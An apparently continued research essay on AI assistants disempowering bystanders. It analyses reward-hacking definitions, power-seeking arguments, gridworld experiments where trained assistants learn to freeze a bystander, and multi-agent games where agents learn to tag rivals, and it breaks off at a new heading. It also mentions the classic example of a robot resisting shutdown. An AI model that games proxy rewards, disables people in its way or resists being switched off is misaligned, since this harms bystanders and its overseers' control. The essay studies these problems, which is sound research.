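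Ward and colleagues argue that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a particular outcome has a further fault. In their example, a recommender's goal is to keep its user watching. The user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the recommender but one that it cannot cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the recommender intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues' own definition excludes anything that the agent does not believe it can influence. Suppose the patient sometimes went home early and left the nurse a clear corridor all day. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the robot might intend his departure and not the freezes that it carried out.

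Intention and blame can also come apart. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure how blameworthy an action is for an outcome by how much likelier it makes that outcome than an alternative would, reduced if the alternative is more costly:

blame = increase in probability × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N.

N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes costs matter less. These costs are meant to be things such as effort or danger, but one could also count a loss to the user. If the robot is certain to stop the patient by freezing him and certain not to otherwise, and N is 20, the nurse's 2 extra arrivals reduce the blame for freezing him from 1 to 0.9. In the hallway, stepping aside would have meant no loss to the user. If the push was certain to trap the bystander and stepping aside was certain not to, the blame for trapping him is 1. So a careless side effect can be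 more blameworthy than a deliberate means, which seems reasonable when the side effect could have been avoided without any loss to the user.

### Testing a trained assistant

Ward and colleagues also offer a test that needs no access to an agent's beliefs or objective. The experimenter fixes the outcome in the environment and sees whether the agent behaves differently. They apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game where the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

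To test an assistant that freezes the bystander, an experimenter could hold the bystander still by some other method and count how often the assistant still uses the freeze action. If the assistant stopped freezing and did something more useful, it had probably been freezing the bystander to keep it still. If it went on freezing, it may have been using the action to leave the boxes alone. Yang and colleagues do not report a test like this, so the claim that the user gains from the immobility itself remains a plausible inference.

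In this test, freezing a bystander that is certain to stay still would not affect the score, so an assistant with nothing else to do may continue out of habit. Ward and colleagues' proof that behaviour reveals intention assumes that the agent acts optimally under every intervention and chooses one policy over another only when it earns strictly more. The experimenter should therefore include a box worth moving, so that an unnecessary freeze lowers the score. It would also help if the assistant had sometimes met a stationary bystander in training, since otherwise its behaviour towards one may mean very little.

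A change in behaviour can also mislead. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Most likely, the added sentence made the request look dangerous, but a naive application of the test would imply that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Similarly, an experimenter who keeps a bystander still in order to fix the outcome also changes what the assistant observes.

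### When a freeze counts as reward hacking

None of this settles whether a freeze is reward hacking, because that depends on a second objective, the one the designers really care about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions, which can be a proxy and the true reward. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under each. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

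J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from one policy to the other improves matters by one measure and makes them worse by the other. The invented shift provides two policies:

| Objective | Patient left alone | Patient frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Measured: the nurse's arrivals | 10 | 12 |
| True, if it counts both people equally | 20 | 16 |
| True, if it counts only the nurse | 10 | 12 |

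If the hospital cares about both people equally, freezing is a hack, because it raises the measured objective by 2 and lowers the true one by 4. It is not a hack if the hospital cares only about the nurse, because the two objectives are then the same. In that case, any complaint should be about the hospital, since the robot did what the hospital wanted.

Between these extremes, the answer depends on how much the patient counts. If one of his arrivals is worth w of the nurse's, freezing adds 2 to the true objective and subtracts 6w, so it is a hack if w is more than 1/3. Comparing just two policies is a legitimate way to apply the definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does the same in one of its proofs, with a reference policy and a policy that is optimal for the current reward estimate.

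The table would be the same if the robot had stopped the patient by accident, so an assistant can hack its reward whether stopping a bystander is a side effect or a means. It can also use a bystander's immobility as a means without reward hacking, if its designers don't care about the bystander.

With only two policies, many proxies are safe. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that can choose any policy, including those that act at random with any probabilities. They show that a proxy can then be hacked unless it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or one of the two gives every policy the same value. This is because total reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so each reward function defines a direction in which a policy can improve. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change to a policy raises one reward and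 lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this result. It also gives a corrected version of a more encouraging result, that for a finite set of policies, under a mild condition, there is always a useful proxy that can't be hacked.

The result means that an assistant's objective that counts only the user is hackable in principle whenever the true objective gives the bystander enough weight to affect its ranking of policies. An objective can very easily count as hackable in this sense, though, even if the loss is tiny or training never goes near the policies in question. Skalse and colleagues call their own definitions conservative.

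Their cleaning-robot example shows more clearly when an omission is dangerous. Suppose cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen is worth 1 each. A robot rewarded only for the attic and the bedroom can't hack that reward, as long as it only chooses which rooms to clean. A robot rewarded only for the attic can, because it will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth twice as much. An omission is safe here if everything left out is worth no more, combined, than any single thing included. A bystander's freedom of movement is unlikely to meet that condition.

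Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reached a stronger conclusion in 2020. As Skalse and colleagues summarise it, optimising an objective that depends on only some of the features people care about can drive the true reward arbitrarily low, if marginal utility decreases and opportunity cost increases. The nurse and the patient compete for corridor space, so the worry partly applies here. But freezing the patient can't take more from him than the control he has, and once he is out of the way, keeping him frozen doesn't help the nurse any further. So the ward robot has a reason to take what helps the nurse, which may be much less than everything the patient has.

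### Hacking that grows with training

Reward hacking may not be visible at first. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) and Pan and colleagues (2022) in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Pan and colleagues wrote proxy rewards by hand for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. These results are old and come from systems much less capable than current ones, and because the settings were hand-picked, the share with reward hacking is weak evidence of how common the problem is. But the experiments show that early progress is a poor guarantee that the true reward will keep rising with the proxy.

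The ward robot could follow the same pattern. Suppose the nurse and the patient each make 6 arrivals before training. The robot first learns to move trolleys out of the corridor, which raises both to 10. Later it learns when to lock the brakes, which raises the nurse's arrivals to 12 and reduces the patient's to 4. The total rises from 12 to 20 and then falls to 16, but engineers who looked only at the nurse's score would see steady improvement.

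The second stage might also begin suddenly. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that, with better optimisation, learned to cartwheel and outperformed previous agents by so much that it broke the simulator. Freezing could increase just as suddenly once an assistant learns to time it.

Freezing should become more common during training if it raises the score, but that increase isn't enough to show reward hacking. To show reward hacking, someone also has to record what happens to the bystander and decide how much the bystander's loss matters.

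### Do most goals favour control over others?

A much broader argument, called *instrumental convergence*, would predict trouble for nearly any objective. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that some means are useful for many different ends, so agents with very different goals may pursue the same means. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches coffee and resists being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Alexander Turner and colleagues later expressed Omohundro and Bostrom's idea mathematically for optimal policies. Yang and colleagues take that work to suggest that most reward functions favour keeping as many future choices as possible. People who expect advanced AI to seek power over humanity often rely on instrumental convergence.

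*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that the argument conflates the claim that power would make many goals more likely to be achieved with the claim that agents with those goals will pursue power. The second claim is much harder to show, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice all the others for one. To conclude that power-seeking would lead to catastrophe, proponents would have to show that artificial agents care so little about the consequences that they would accept humanity's complete disempowerment to gain power.

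Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. He finds at least some truth in it but doubts that it predicts very much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without knowing its final goals. He thinks the claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

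The freezing case depends very little on this argument. It involves one known objective and one action that sometimes raises it, so it doesn't matter what most goals would favour. The argument is least necessary for an assistant trained on empowerment, because its designers have made the user's options the objective.

The objection about competing goals is also weaker here. A person who wants an empty corridor usually has other goals, such as not hurting patients, and so leaves the patients' brakes alone. The ward robot's objective includes only the nurse's arrivals, so nothing in it counts against gaining two more arrivals. The engineers wrote the objective that way, and an assistant with broader training might well have other goals that count against the gain.

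Tarsney's doubt applies even in a single corridor. Freezing a patient in an alcove helps the nurse and freezing one in a doorway she needs hinders her, but both give the robot the same control over the patient. If we knew only that the robot tends to gain control over people, we could not predict where it would freeze the patient, or whether it would move a trolley instead.

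## Gridworld experiments in which an assistant could freeze a bystander

Only experiments can show whether training leads an assistant to freeze people. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduced Disempower-Grid, an open-source collection of small simulated worlds in which an assistant helps one of two people. Each world is a grid of cells with walls, boxes and goals. Experimenters choose the grid size and the number of boxes, and can switch off the freeze action.

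Yang and colleagues reported in an earlier conference abstract that raising one person's empowerment may disempower others, but they did not mention freezing. The full paper has two versions with different experiments, and their results on freezing seem to conflict.

### One grid designed by hand

In the first version, dated 6 November 2025, the assistant that could freeze people had no body. It could move any box on the grid or freeze the bystander for four steps. The researchers designed the layout by hand and trained the user's and the bystander's policies before training the assistant in five separate runs. The assistant's objective did not include the bystander.

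As training went on, the assistant froze the bystander more often, the user's empowerment rose, and the bystander's empowerment fell further below what it would have been under the reference policy. The freeze rates appear only in a chart, so the size of the effect is hard to estimate.

The rise suggests that freezing was useful to the assistant. Having five runs makes a fluke less likely, although all five used the same layout.

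The reason freezing became more common is less clear. The assistant was also learning where to put the boxes, and that alone could have raised the user's empowerment. The assistant may also have frozen the bystander only as a way to leave well-placed boxes alone. A useful control would be to train the same assistant on the same grid without the freeze action. If the user then ended up with clearly less empowerment, the freezes had probably been helping.

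A single layout can show that something happens, but not how often. The researchers also chose this layout, presumably because it was interesting.

### Four hundred random layouts

For the revised version, the researchers generated 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. Walls, boxes, goals and starting positions varied. The user and the bystander now walked to their goals using A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, instead of trained policies. A freeze lasted three steps instead of four.

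For each layout, the researchers trained one assistant on effective empowerment and another on goal inference. Training ran for 250 rounds, each with 100 parallel copies of the layout and 50 steps per copy, for a total of 1.25 million steps. They measured the bystander's empowerment only after training.

The layouts are only partly random. The program that generates them looks for a starting cell where boxes can easily trap the user, puts boxes around it, and places any remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest route. So the user always starts in need of help, and the bystander usually starts with a clear path. Both features seem reasonable for a study of assistance, but they make the results a poor guide to how often an assistant would disempower someone in an ordinary building.

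The table shows the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander, with standard errors. The last column is a chi-square statistic for the difference between the two objectives. If the objectives were equally harmful, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time.

| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a body; pushes boxes next to it | 43% ± 5.0 | 49% ± 5.0 | 0.72 |
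| Has a body; pushes or pulls boxes next to it | 56% ± 5.0 | 61% ± 4.9 | 0.51 |
| Has no body; moves any box | 31% ± 4.6 | 58% ± 4.9 | 14.76 |
| Has no body; moves any box or freezes the bystander | 27% ± 4.4 | 96% ± 2.0 | 100.54 |

The choice of objective made little difference for assistants with bodies but a very large difference for assistants that could freeze people. The researchers tested both objectives on the same 100 layouts, so the layout can't explain that difference. The last row implies that in at least 69 of those layouts, the goal-inference assistant disempowered the bystander and the empowerment assistant did not, which is a stronger result than the chi-square provides.

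Comparisons between rows are weaker because each kind of assistant had its own 100 layouts. Under goal inference, the rise from 58% to 96% is much too large to be due to chance. Under empowerment, adding the freeze action had no detectable effect on the rate of disempowerment. The researchers describe a drop, but the difference between 31 and 27 layouts out of 100 is not statistically significant (chi-square about 0.39).

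A more capable assistant was not always more harmful. Under empowerment, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant lost its body and could move any box. The researchers suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to harm the bystander by accident. The rate may also have fallen because an assistant without a body can't stand in anybody's way. In the sampled layouts, assistants with bodies did much of their harm by standing on the bystander's goal or in a narrow gap. The researchers saw assistants stand on the bystander's goal under empowerment but not under goal inference, which might explain why losing the body reduced harm much less under goal inference.

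### How the researchers estimate empowerment

Why would freezing matter so much under one objective and so little under the other? The researchers' explanation depends on how they calculate empowerment. They use a Monte Carlo estimate, which means that they simulate many random futures and count what happens. To score the user's position at a given moment, the program does the following:

1. It copies the current state of the grid and picks one of the user's possible actions.
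2. In the copy, the user takes that action while all the other agents act at random.
3. For two more steps every agent acts at random, including the user. The program then records the user's cell.
4. It repeats this many times for the same action, and then for every other action. Each action a now has a distribution Pₐ over the cells x where the user might end up.
5. It averages these distributions to get P and calculates how far each one differs from the average.

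The result is

estimated empowerment = average over actions a of Σₓ Pₐ(x) log₂[Pₐ(x) / P(x)].

If every action leads to the same distribution, each ratio is 1, each logarithm is 0, and the user has no empowerment.

In the three-cell corridor, suppose the bystander stays frozen in the alcove for all three simulated steps. If the user's first action is to go left, two random moves later the user is on the left with probability 5/9, in the middle with probability 3/9 and on the right with probability 1/9. Going right first swaps the left and right probabilities, and staying put first gives 1/3 for each cell. The formula gives 0.156 bits, about a tenth of the 1.585 bits from the one-step calculation.

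The figure is so low because only the first action counts as the user's choice. The user's next two moves are random, so they count as noise that obscures the effect of the first. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines empowerment more broadly. Under its definition, the person sees the result of each step before choosing the next action, and every choice counts as control. With three actions and three steps, this measure could in principle reach 4.75 bits, while the Monte Carlo estimate cannot exceed 1.58 bits.

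The estimate also departs from the theory in the revised version. In the theory, a person's empowerment depends on the assistant's policy, but in the simulated futures every agent acts at random, including the assistant if we take the pseudocode literally. An assistant trained on this score is therefore rewarded for leaving the grid in a state where the user's next move would matter even if everyone acted at random from then on, and not for what it plans to do in the next three steps.

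### Whether a random bystander removes the reason to freeze

The researchers suggest that the empowerment assistant seldom has a reason to freeze the bystander because the simulated bystander moves at random. The score already accounts for these movements, so the assistant can anticipate them without having to stop them.

The Monte Carlo estimate fully accounts for a bystander who moves at random, but such a bystander may still make the user's actions unreliable and so lower the estimate. In the corridor, the estimate for the user is 0.085 bits when the bystander moves at random. Freezing the bystander in the alcove for all three steps raises it to 0.156 bits, an increase of about 82%, which is twice the relative gain in the one-step calculation.

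The gain exists only if the simulated futures include the freeze. Each simulation starts from a copy of the current state. If that state contains a countdown of the steps the bystander must stay still, the simulated bystander stays still too, and the assistant is rewarded for the freeze. If there is no countdown, or the simulation doesn't use it, the simulated bystander starts moving immediately, and the user's score is 0.085 bits with or without a freeze. The assistant then has little incentive to freeze anybody, but only because the simulation leaves out the freeze's effect. The published pseudocode doesn't specify which case applies.

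The results for the bystander offer a clue, because the pseudocode estimates the bystander's empowerment in the same way. If the simulations include the freeze, a frozen bystander's first action does nothing, so every action leads to the same distribution and the estimate is zero. Even a freeze of one simulated step has this effect, because only the first action counts. If the simulations ignore the freeze, a frozen bystander scores the same as a free one in the same cell, and freezing can lower the score only indirectly, by keeping the bystander in a cell where the score is low. It would be surprising if such indirect losses alone raised the rate under goal inference from 58% to 96%.

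So the simulations probably include the freeze. If they do, the empowerment assistant has some reason to freeze a bystander who is about to get in the user's way, and the researchers' explanation for the 27% is at best incomplete.

The rate may also have stayed low for other reasons. The user starts the run boxed in, so at first almost any useful box move is worth more than a freeze. A bystander who wanders at random also rarely interferes with the user within three simulated steps unless the two are already close together.

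Timing may matter as well. In the one-step calculation, even a randomly timed freeze helped the corridor user on average, which suggested that empowerment assistants would learn to freeze fairly easily. The Monte Carlo estimate removes this advantage. Freezing the bystander in the right-hand cell for three steps leaves the user only 0.008 bits, so a randomly timed freeze yields 0.082 bits on average, slightly less than the 0.085 bits when the bystander moves freely. An assistant at the start of training would therefore gain nothing from freezing until it learned when to do it.

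The estimate can be higher when the bystander gets in the user's way. If the freeze in the alcove covers only the first of the three simulated steps, the corridor user scores 0.182 bits, more than if the bystander stayed out of the way throughout. The score is higher because the bystander later blocks some of the user's random moves, which preserves the effect of the first move but doesn't give the user more control. An assistant trained on the estimate may therefore do things that exact empowerment would not reward, so its behaviour is only indirect evidence about empowerment as an objective.

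### Freezing people for the sake of a known goal

The goal-inference result is easier to understand, because a bystander who walks across the user's route delays the user, and freezing the bystander can prevent that. The researchers suggest that the assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's inferred goal, and that freezing the bystander effectively removes it.

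The researchers watched sample runs from the layouts where the bystander lost the most empowerment. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, it did so repeatedly, whenever the bystander tried to move while the user was nearby. This is fairly good evidence that the freezes were related to the user, because an assistant that used them only to pass the time would have no reason to wait for the user to come close.

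The empowerment assistant had the same freeze action on the same layouts but disempowered the bystander far less often. If freezing were mainly a safe way to do nothing, both assistants would probably use it that way. The comparison isn't perfect, because an empowerment assistant may nearly always find some box worth moving, while a goal-inference assistant runs out of useful moves as soon as the user's route is clear.

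The sample runs come from the worst layouts and may not be typical. The 96% figure also counts every layout where the bystander lost empowerment, whether or not the assistant froze anyone. Without a freeze action, the goal-inference assistant still disempowered the bystander in 58% of layouts, and it could use the same methods when it had one. The results support the claim that adding the freeze action made disempowerment much more common under goal inference, but not that freezing occurred in 96% of layouts.

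"Goal inference" may be a misleading name for what the researchers tested. They describe an assistant that infers the user's goal and acts on it, but they write in their appendix that an assistant trained to get the user to a goal can observe which goal the user has. If so, the experiment tested an assistant that was certain of its user's goal, which is when a goal-based assistant has the strongest reason to freeze a bystander who is in the way. An assistant that had to infer the goal from the user's movements might freeze people less at the beginning of a run, when it was unsure where the user was going.

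The user's route planner may also make freezing more attractive than it was in the corridor. There, freezing the bystander in the wrong place was worse for the user than not freezing them at all. On an open grid, the user can plan a route around a person who stands still, but a moving person may step into the route after the user has chosen it. If this is right, the assistant could learn to freeze people without learning much about timing. The researchers could check this by comparing open layouts with ones that have narrow passages, where a badly timed freeze would do more harm to the user.

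### A random assistant as the standard of comparison

All the percentages depend on the comparison with an assistant that acts at random. When the trained assistant has a freeze action, the random one presumably has and uses it too.

Using a random assistant as the baseline could matter a lot. Suppose the assistant has nine possible actions, which are pushing either of two boxes in any of four directions and freezing the bystander. A random assistant would choose to freeze at one step in nine. Since each freeze lasts three steps, the bystander would be unable to move about 30% of the time (1 − (8/9)³ ≈ 0.30). If we ignore the effects of moving boxes, the bystander would have about 70% of the empowerment they would have if left alone. Now suppose a trained assistant never froze anybody but blocked enough routes to reduce the bystander's empowerment by a quarter. It would not count as disempowering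 them, because the remaining 75% is more than the random assistant would leave them.

The last two rows of the table may therefore use different standards. Without the freeze action, the trained assistant has to leave the bystander at least as well off as one who is never frozen, but with it, the assistant only has to match the outcome for a bystander frozen at random. Harm could therefore have increased even though the rates under empowerment are similar, at 31% and 27%. The 96% under goal inference is also more striking, because it means that the bystander nearly always did worse than with an assistant that froze them at random. An assistant that does nothing would be a better reference, although a failure to help would then no longer count as disempowerment, as the case of the bystander behind a box showed.

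The definition of disempowerment requires only that the bystander's total be lower than under the reference, by any amount. If the researchers counted layouts by that definition alone, an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would still appear to disempower them in about half the layouts, because random variation would lower the total as often as raise it.

With 100 layouts, chance alone would usually give a rate between 40% and 60%. That range includes both rates for the assistant that only pushes boxes, the 56% for the empowerment assistant that also pulls, and the 58% for the goal-inference assistant without a body. The 61% is just outside it. On this reading, the headline range of 27% to 96% describes most of the conditions poorly, and the two low rates mean that the empowerment assistant without a body usually left the bystander no worse off than the random one did. This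 is plausible because moving a box out of the user's way may also move it out of the bystander's.

If a layout counted only when the fall was statistically clear, chance would produce rates well below 50%, and the figures in the middle of the table would be more worrying. Either way, chance can't explain the gap between 27% and 96%. The average size of the bystander's loss would be more informative than the share of layouts, because the share counts a tiny loss of control the same as a total one.

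A bystander who loses empowerment also doesn't necessarily reach fewer goals. In simulations of random one-step environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with a measure of how likely a person is to attain each of several possible goals. The two measures were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time. The simulations had one human and no bystander, so they don't test freezing directly, but they are a reason to look at the bystander's rewards as well. Yang and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that helping one person could significantly reduce another's rewards, and in the revised version they plot rewards for the sampled layouts. The percentages in the table are based on empowerment alone.

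### People who never learn

The user and the bystander in the revised version keep the same policies throughout. The researchers call them adaptive because they act on their own goals, but following a route planner is a very limited kind of adapting. Even if the assistant had frozen the planner-controlled bystander many times before, the bystander would still walk towards the user.

A real bystander would probably start to avoid the user after a few freezes. The assistant would then need to freeze them less often, but they would in practice have given up part of the building. The Monte Carlo estimate would not reflect this loss, because it is calculated as if the bystander moved at random and would still include places they no longer dare to enter. Their estimated empowerment might even recover.

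Other reactions could make freezing less useful. The bystander might wait until the user had passed, leaving no conflict to prevent, or might complain to the user. On a hospital ward, the user would be a nurse with her own reasons to care about patients. The simulated user never objects and keeps walking to the goal. The researchers list bystanders who respond to repeated disempowerment as a topic for future work.

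The grid's small size exaggerates some of this. On an open five-by-five grid, the longest direct route takes eight steps, so a three-step freeze takes up a large part of any trip. Two people on 25 cells, some of them filled by walls and boxes, will also meet often. In a larger space, the same freeze would take up a smaller share of the bystander's trip, and the assistant would have fewer chances to use it.

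### How far the two versions disagree

In the first version, the researchers trained assistants only on goal-free measures of the user's freedom, and freezing rose during training. In the revised version, they report that a goal-free objective gives the assistant little reason to freeze people, and that the problem comes from goal inference. Read quickly, the revised version seems to retract the earlier result. But the researchers changed almost everything about the experiment at once:

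| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | One grid designed by hand | 100 random 5×5 grids for each kind of assistant |
| Length of a freeze | 4 steps | 3 steps |
| User and bystander | Policies trained beforehand | Route planners |
| Objectives | Goal-free only | Empowerment and goal inference |
| Main result on freezing | Freeze use over the course of training | Share of layouts where the bystander does worse than under a random assistant |

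The results in the last row measure different things, so a rise in freezing is compatible with a disempowerment rate of 27%, even on similar layouts. An assistant could freeze the bystander more often as training goes on and still leave them better off than a random assistant would, for instance by opening up a large part of the grid between freezes.

The 27% rate is also consistent with the result from the original grid. The empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 of 100 random layouts, so a researcher who designed a layout by hand to study the problem could easily have come up with one like those 27. A further set of layouts in the revised version supports this. In 110 grids where people had to pick up a key before they could enter a goal, an assistant trained on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106, or 96%, the same rate as for goal inference with freezing.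 Empowerment evidently isn't safe for bystanders in general, and whether it looks safe depends heavily on the kind of layout.

The revised version weakens any claim that training on empowerment will usually lead an assistant to freeze people. It also gives a reason to worry about the more ordinary objective of getting the user to a goal. Designers are more likely to build an assistant with that objective than one that maximises mutual information, and the goal-directed assistant disempowered bystanders in nearly every layout once it could freeze them.

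Neither version appears to have been independently replicated. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add to the theory of empowerment, but their setting has no bystander. Repeating the bottom row of the results, with 100 layouts and two objectives, would take about ten hours on a single graphics card, since training one assistant on one layout took the researchers about three minutes.

A more useful experiment would train assistants on both objectives in the hand-designed grid, with the same people and the same length of freeze, and record how often each assistant freezes the bystander. Running the empowerment assistant twice, first with the freeze included in the simulated futures and then without it, would test the researchers' explanation directly. If the assistant froze the bystander often in the first run but not in the second, its expectation that the bystander moves at random could not by itself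 explain its restraint in the random layouts.

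## Games in which learning agents remove their rivals

In Disempower-Grid, an assistant froze the bystander more often as training went on. Years earlier, researchers had built games in which learning agents could disable one another. Those researchers had different aims and used different algorithms, so their results are some independent evidence about the trend in Disempower-Grid. In most of the earlier games, though, each agent worked for itself and disabled its competitors.

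### Tagging a rival in Gathering

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied situations in which selfish behaviour benefits each individual but leaves everyone worse off if all do it. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples on a shared grid. Each apple gives the player who collects it a reward of 1, then disappears and grows back after a set number of steps. Players can also fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits "tag" the other player, removing them from the game for a while. Tagging does not itself change either player's reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself while the other player is gone.

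Each player learned separately, using a neural network that estimated how much future reward each action would bring, and treated the other player as part of the environment. The researchers trained the players for 40 million steps, then measured how often they fired while both were in the game. Players fired more often when apples grew back more slowly or the time-out was longer.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a player can pick up at most one apple every two steps, and two players split the apples that grow. Aiming takes 5 steps, during which the tagger collects nothing, and the time-out lasts 25 steps.

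- If 0.4 apples grow per step, each player gets 0.2 per step when sharing and 0.4 when alone. A tag costs 1 apple and gains 5.
- If 0.8 apples grow per step, each player gets 0.4 when sharing but only 0.5 when alone, because of the limit on picking. A tag costs 2 apples and gains 2.5.
- If 1 apple grows per step, both players are already picking as fast as they can. A tag costs 2.5 apples and gains nothing.

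A short time-out also removes the incentive to tag. In the first case, a time-out of 4 steps would gain the tagger only 0.8 apples, less than it would lose by aiming.

Players that gave more weight to later rewards tagged more, because the extra apples come after the tag. With the researchers' default discount factor of 0.99, 25 steps of extra apples are worth about as much as 22 steps of immediate ones. With a factor of 0.9, they are worth only about 9 steps.

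Players with larger neural networks also tagged more. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving opponent is harder to learn than collecting apples. In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if they are close together when one catches the prey. There, larger networks made players more cooperative, because coordinating the hunt was the harder skill. A larger network seems to help with whatever is difficult and worth learning, so more capable learners are not always more aggressive. Freezing a bystander in Disempower-Grid apparently takes no aiming, so even a small network might learn it, although it would still have to learn when a freeze is useful.

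Giving the players a larger store of past experience, by contrast, reduced tagging. The researchers think this is because practice improves a player's dodging more than its aim. The bystanders in Disempower-Grid had fixed policies, so they could not improve through practice.

There is less evidence about the course of training. Leibo and colleagues write that the differences between environments appeared quite early and mostly lasted, and that when learning changed how often players fired, they almost always fired more. That increase agrees with the rise in freezing, but they illustrate it with a video and give no figures. If the differences appeared early, much of the tagging may also have developed quickly instead of building up throughout training.

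Some of the tagging was probably defensive. When the researchers matched aggressive players against peaceful ones, most of the social dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas. In these, attacking is better for a player whatever the other does, but both players do better if neither attacks than if both do. Two aggressive players tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets. An assistant has no such defensive reason to freeze a bystander who can't freeze anybody.

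### Peace in a shared orchard

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) used a similar game with more agents. Several of them had also worked on Gathering, so the two studies are not fully independent. In this game, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of producing an apple if there are more than four apples around it, a 1% chance if there are one or two, and no chance if there are none. Agents that strip an area bare therefore get nothing more from it until the game resets. A single hit from a beam removes an agent for 25 steps, and again neither agent receives a reward or penalty for it.

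To follow the conflict, the researchers defined a measure called peace:

peace = (N × T − total steps that agents spend in time-out) / T,

where N is the number of agents and T the number of steps in a game. It is the average number of agents in play. If 12 agents play for 1,000 steps and there are 100 tags, the agents lose 2,500 steps between them and peace is 12 − 2.5 = 9.5. Unlike the firing rate in Gathering, peace doesn't count shots that miss.

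Peace rose for roughly the first 900 games, as the agents wandered, found plenty of apples and used the beam less and less. Perolat and colleagues say that the agents detected no benefit from tagging and learned not to do it. That may be true, but peace would probably have risen somewhat even if the agents had learned nothing about tagging. They began by choosing all their actions at random, so about one action in eight was a shot, and the training procedure gradually reduced the share of random actions to a tenth.

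The agents then became so good at harvesting that, between about game 900 and game 1,500, they stripped the orchard too quickly for it to recover. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. With apples scarce, they learned that tagging another agent left more for themselves. They gradually began tagging one another when apples were more plentiful too, and peace fell steadily. Training never made random shots more common, so they can't explain this fall, which makes it better evidence of learning than the earlier rise.

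Anyone who had tested these agents after 900 games would have concluded that the beam was useless to them. Tagging with it became worthwhile only after the agents had improved at something else. The steady increase in freezing that Yang and colleagues saw may therefore not be typical. An assistant could freeze people less at first, while it learns more useful things to do, and then freeze them more once it has done those things.

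Tagging had mixed effects on the group. As agents tagged each other more, the total harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level, because fewer agents were picking at any one time and the apples could grow back. When the researchers switched off the beam, agents often exhausted the orchard before the end of the game. The benefit of tagging depends on a resource that needs time to recover, and a bystander frozen in a corridor gets no similar benefit. The group could also have done better. After 3,000 games, an agent that tagged earned more on average than one that didn't, however many others tagged, but the average over all the agents was highest when seven of them did not tag.

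In the experiment most relevant to assistants, only one of twelve agents could use the disabling beam. It learned to keep the others out of one part of the map, where it harvested apples without using them up, and it earned more than they did. The others generally stripped the rest of the map. None of them could shoot back, so the agent wasn't tagging them in self-defence. Sole use of the beam was enough for it to learn to exclude the others, as long as they competed for the same apples.

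When every agent could tag, rewards were also more unequal on maps whose regions had a single entrance, as the earlier discussion of bottlenecks would suggest. On a map where one region was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up with the first agent that learned to keep them out. Perolat and colleagues warn that individual rewards over training are not enough to describe what is happening in the group.

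### Recent uses of the games

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment recently, although researchers still use the games. *SocialJax* (2025), a test suite of social dilemmas, could make the experiments easier to repeat. It includes shared-resource problems and baseline results for agents trained on individual and on common rewards.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), language models wrote the players' behaviour as Python programs. Ten agents in Gathering all ran the same program, and after each test the model received the average reward per agent and revised the program. In some runs it also received measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. Models given only the reward wrote elaborate combat routines, while those also given the other measures wrote programs that divided the map into territories and did not attack. The number of apples collected hardly changed.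 Agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs together collected 4.59 apples per step with the extra measures and 4.58 without, and those running Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs collected 3.53 with them and 3.47 without.

The combat is surprising because the average reward included the agents that got tagged. Removing agents doesn't protect the supply of apples either, since apples in Gathering grow back on a fixed timer. Gallego describes the combat as a waste of actions. One possible explanation is that the models were trained on text about many games in which a player with a weapon should use it. If so, a language model may disable others even when its objective gives it no reason to.

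However, this doesn't test the 2017 result, because one program controls every agent and no agent chooses for itself whether to attack. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) points out that such control turns the dilemma into a coordination problem.

### Companions that kill the player's enemies

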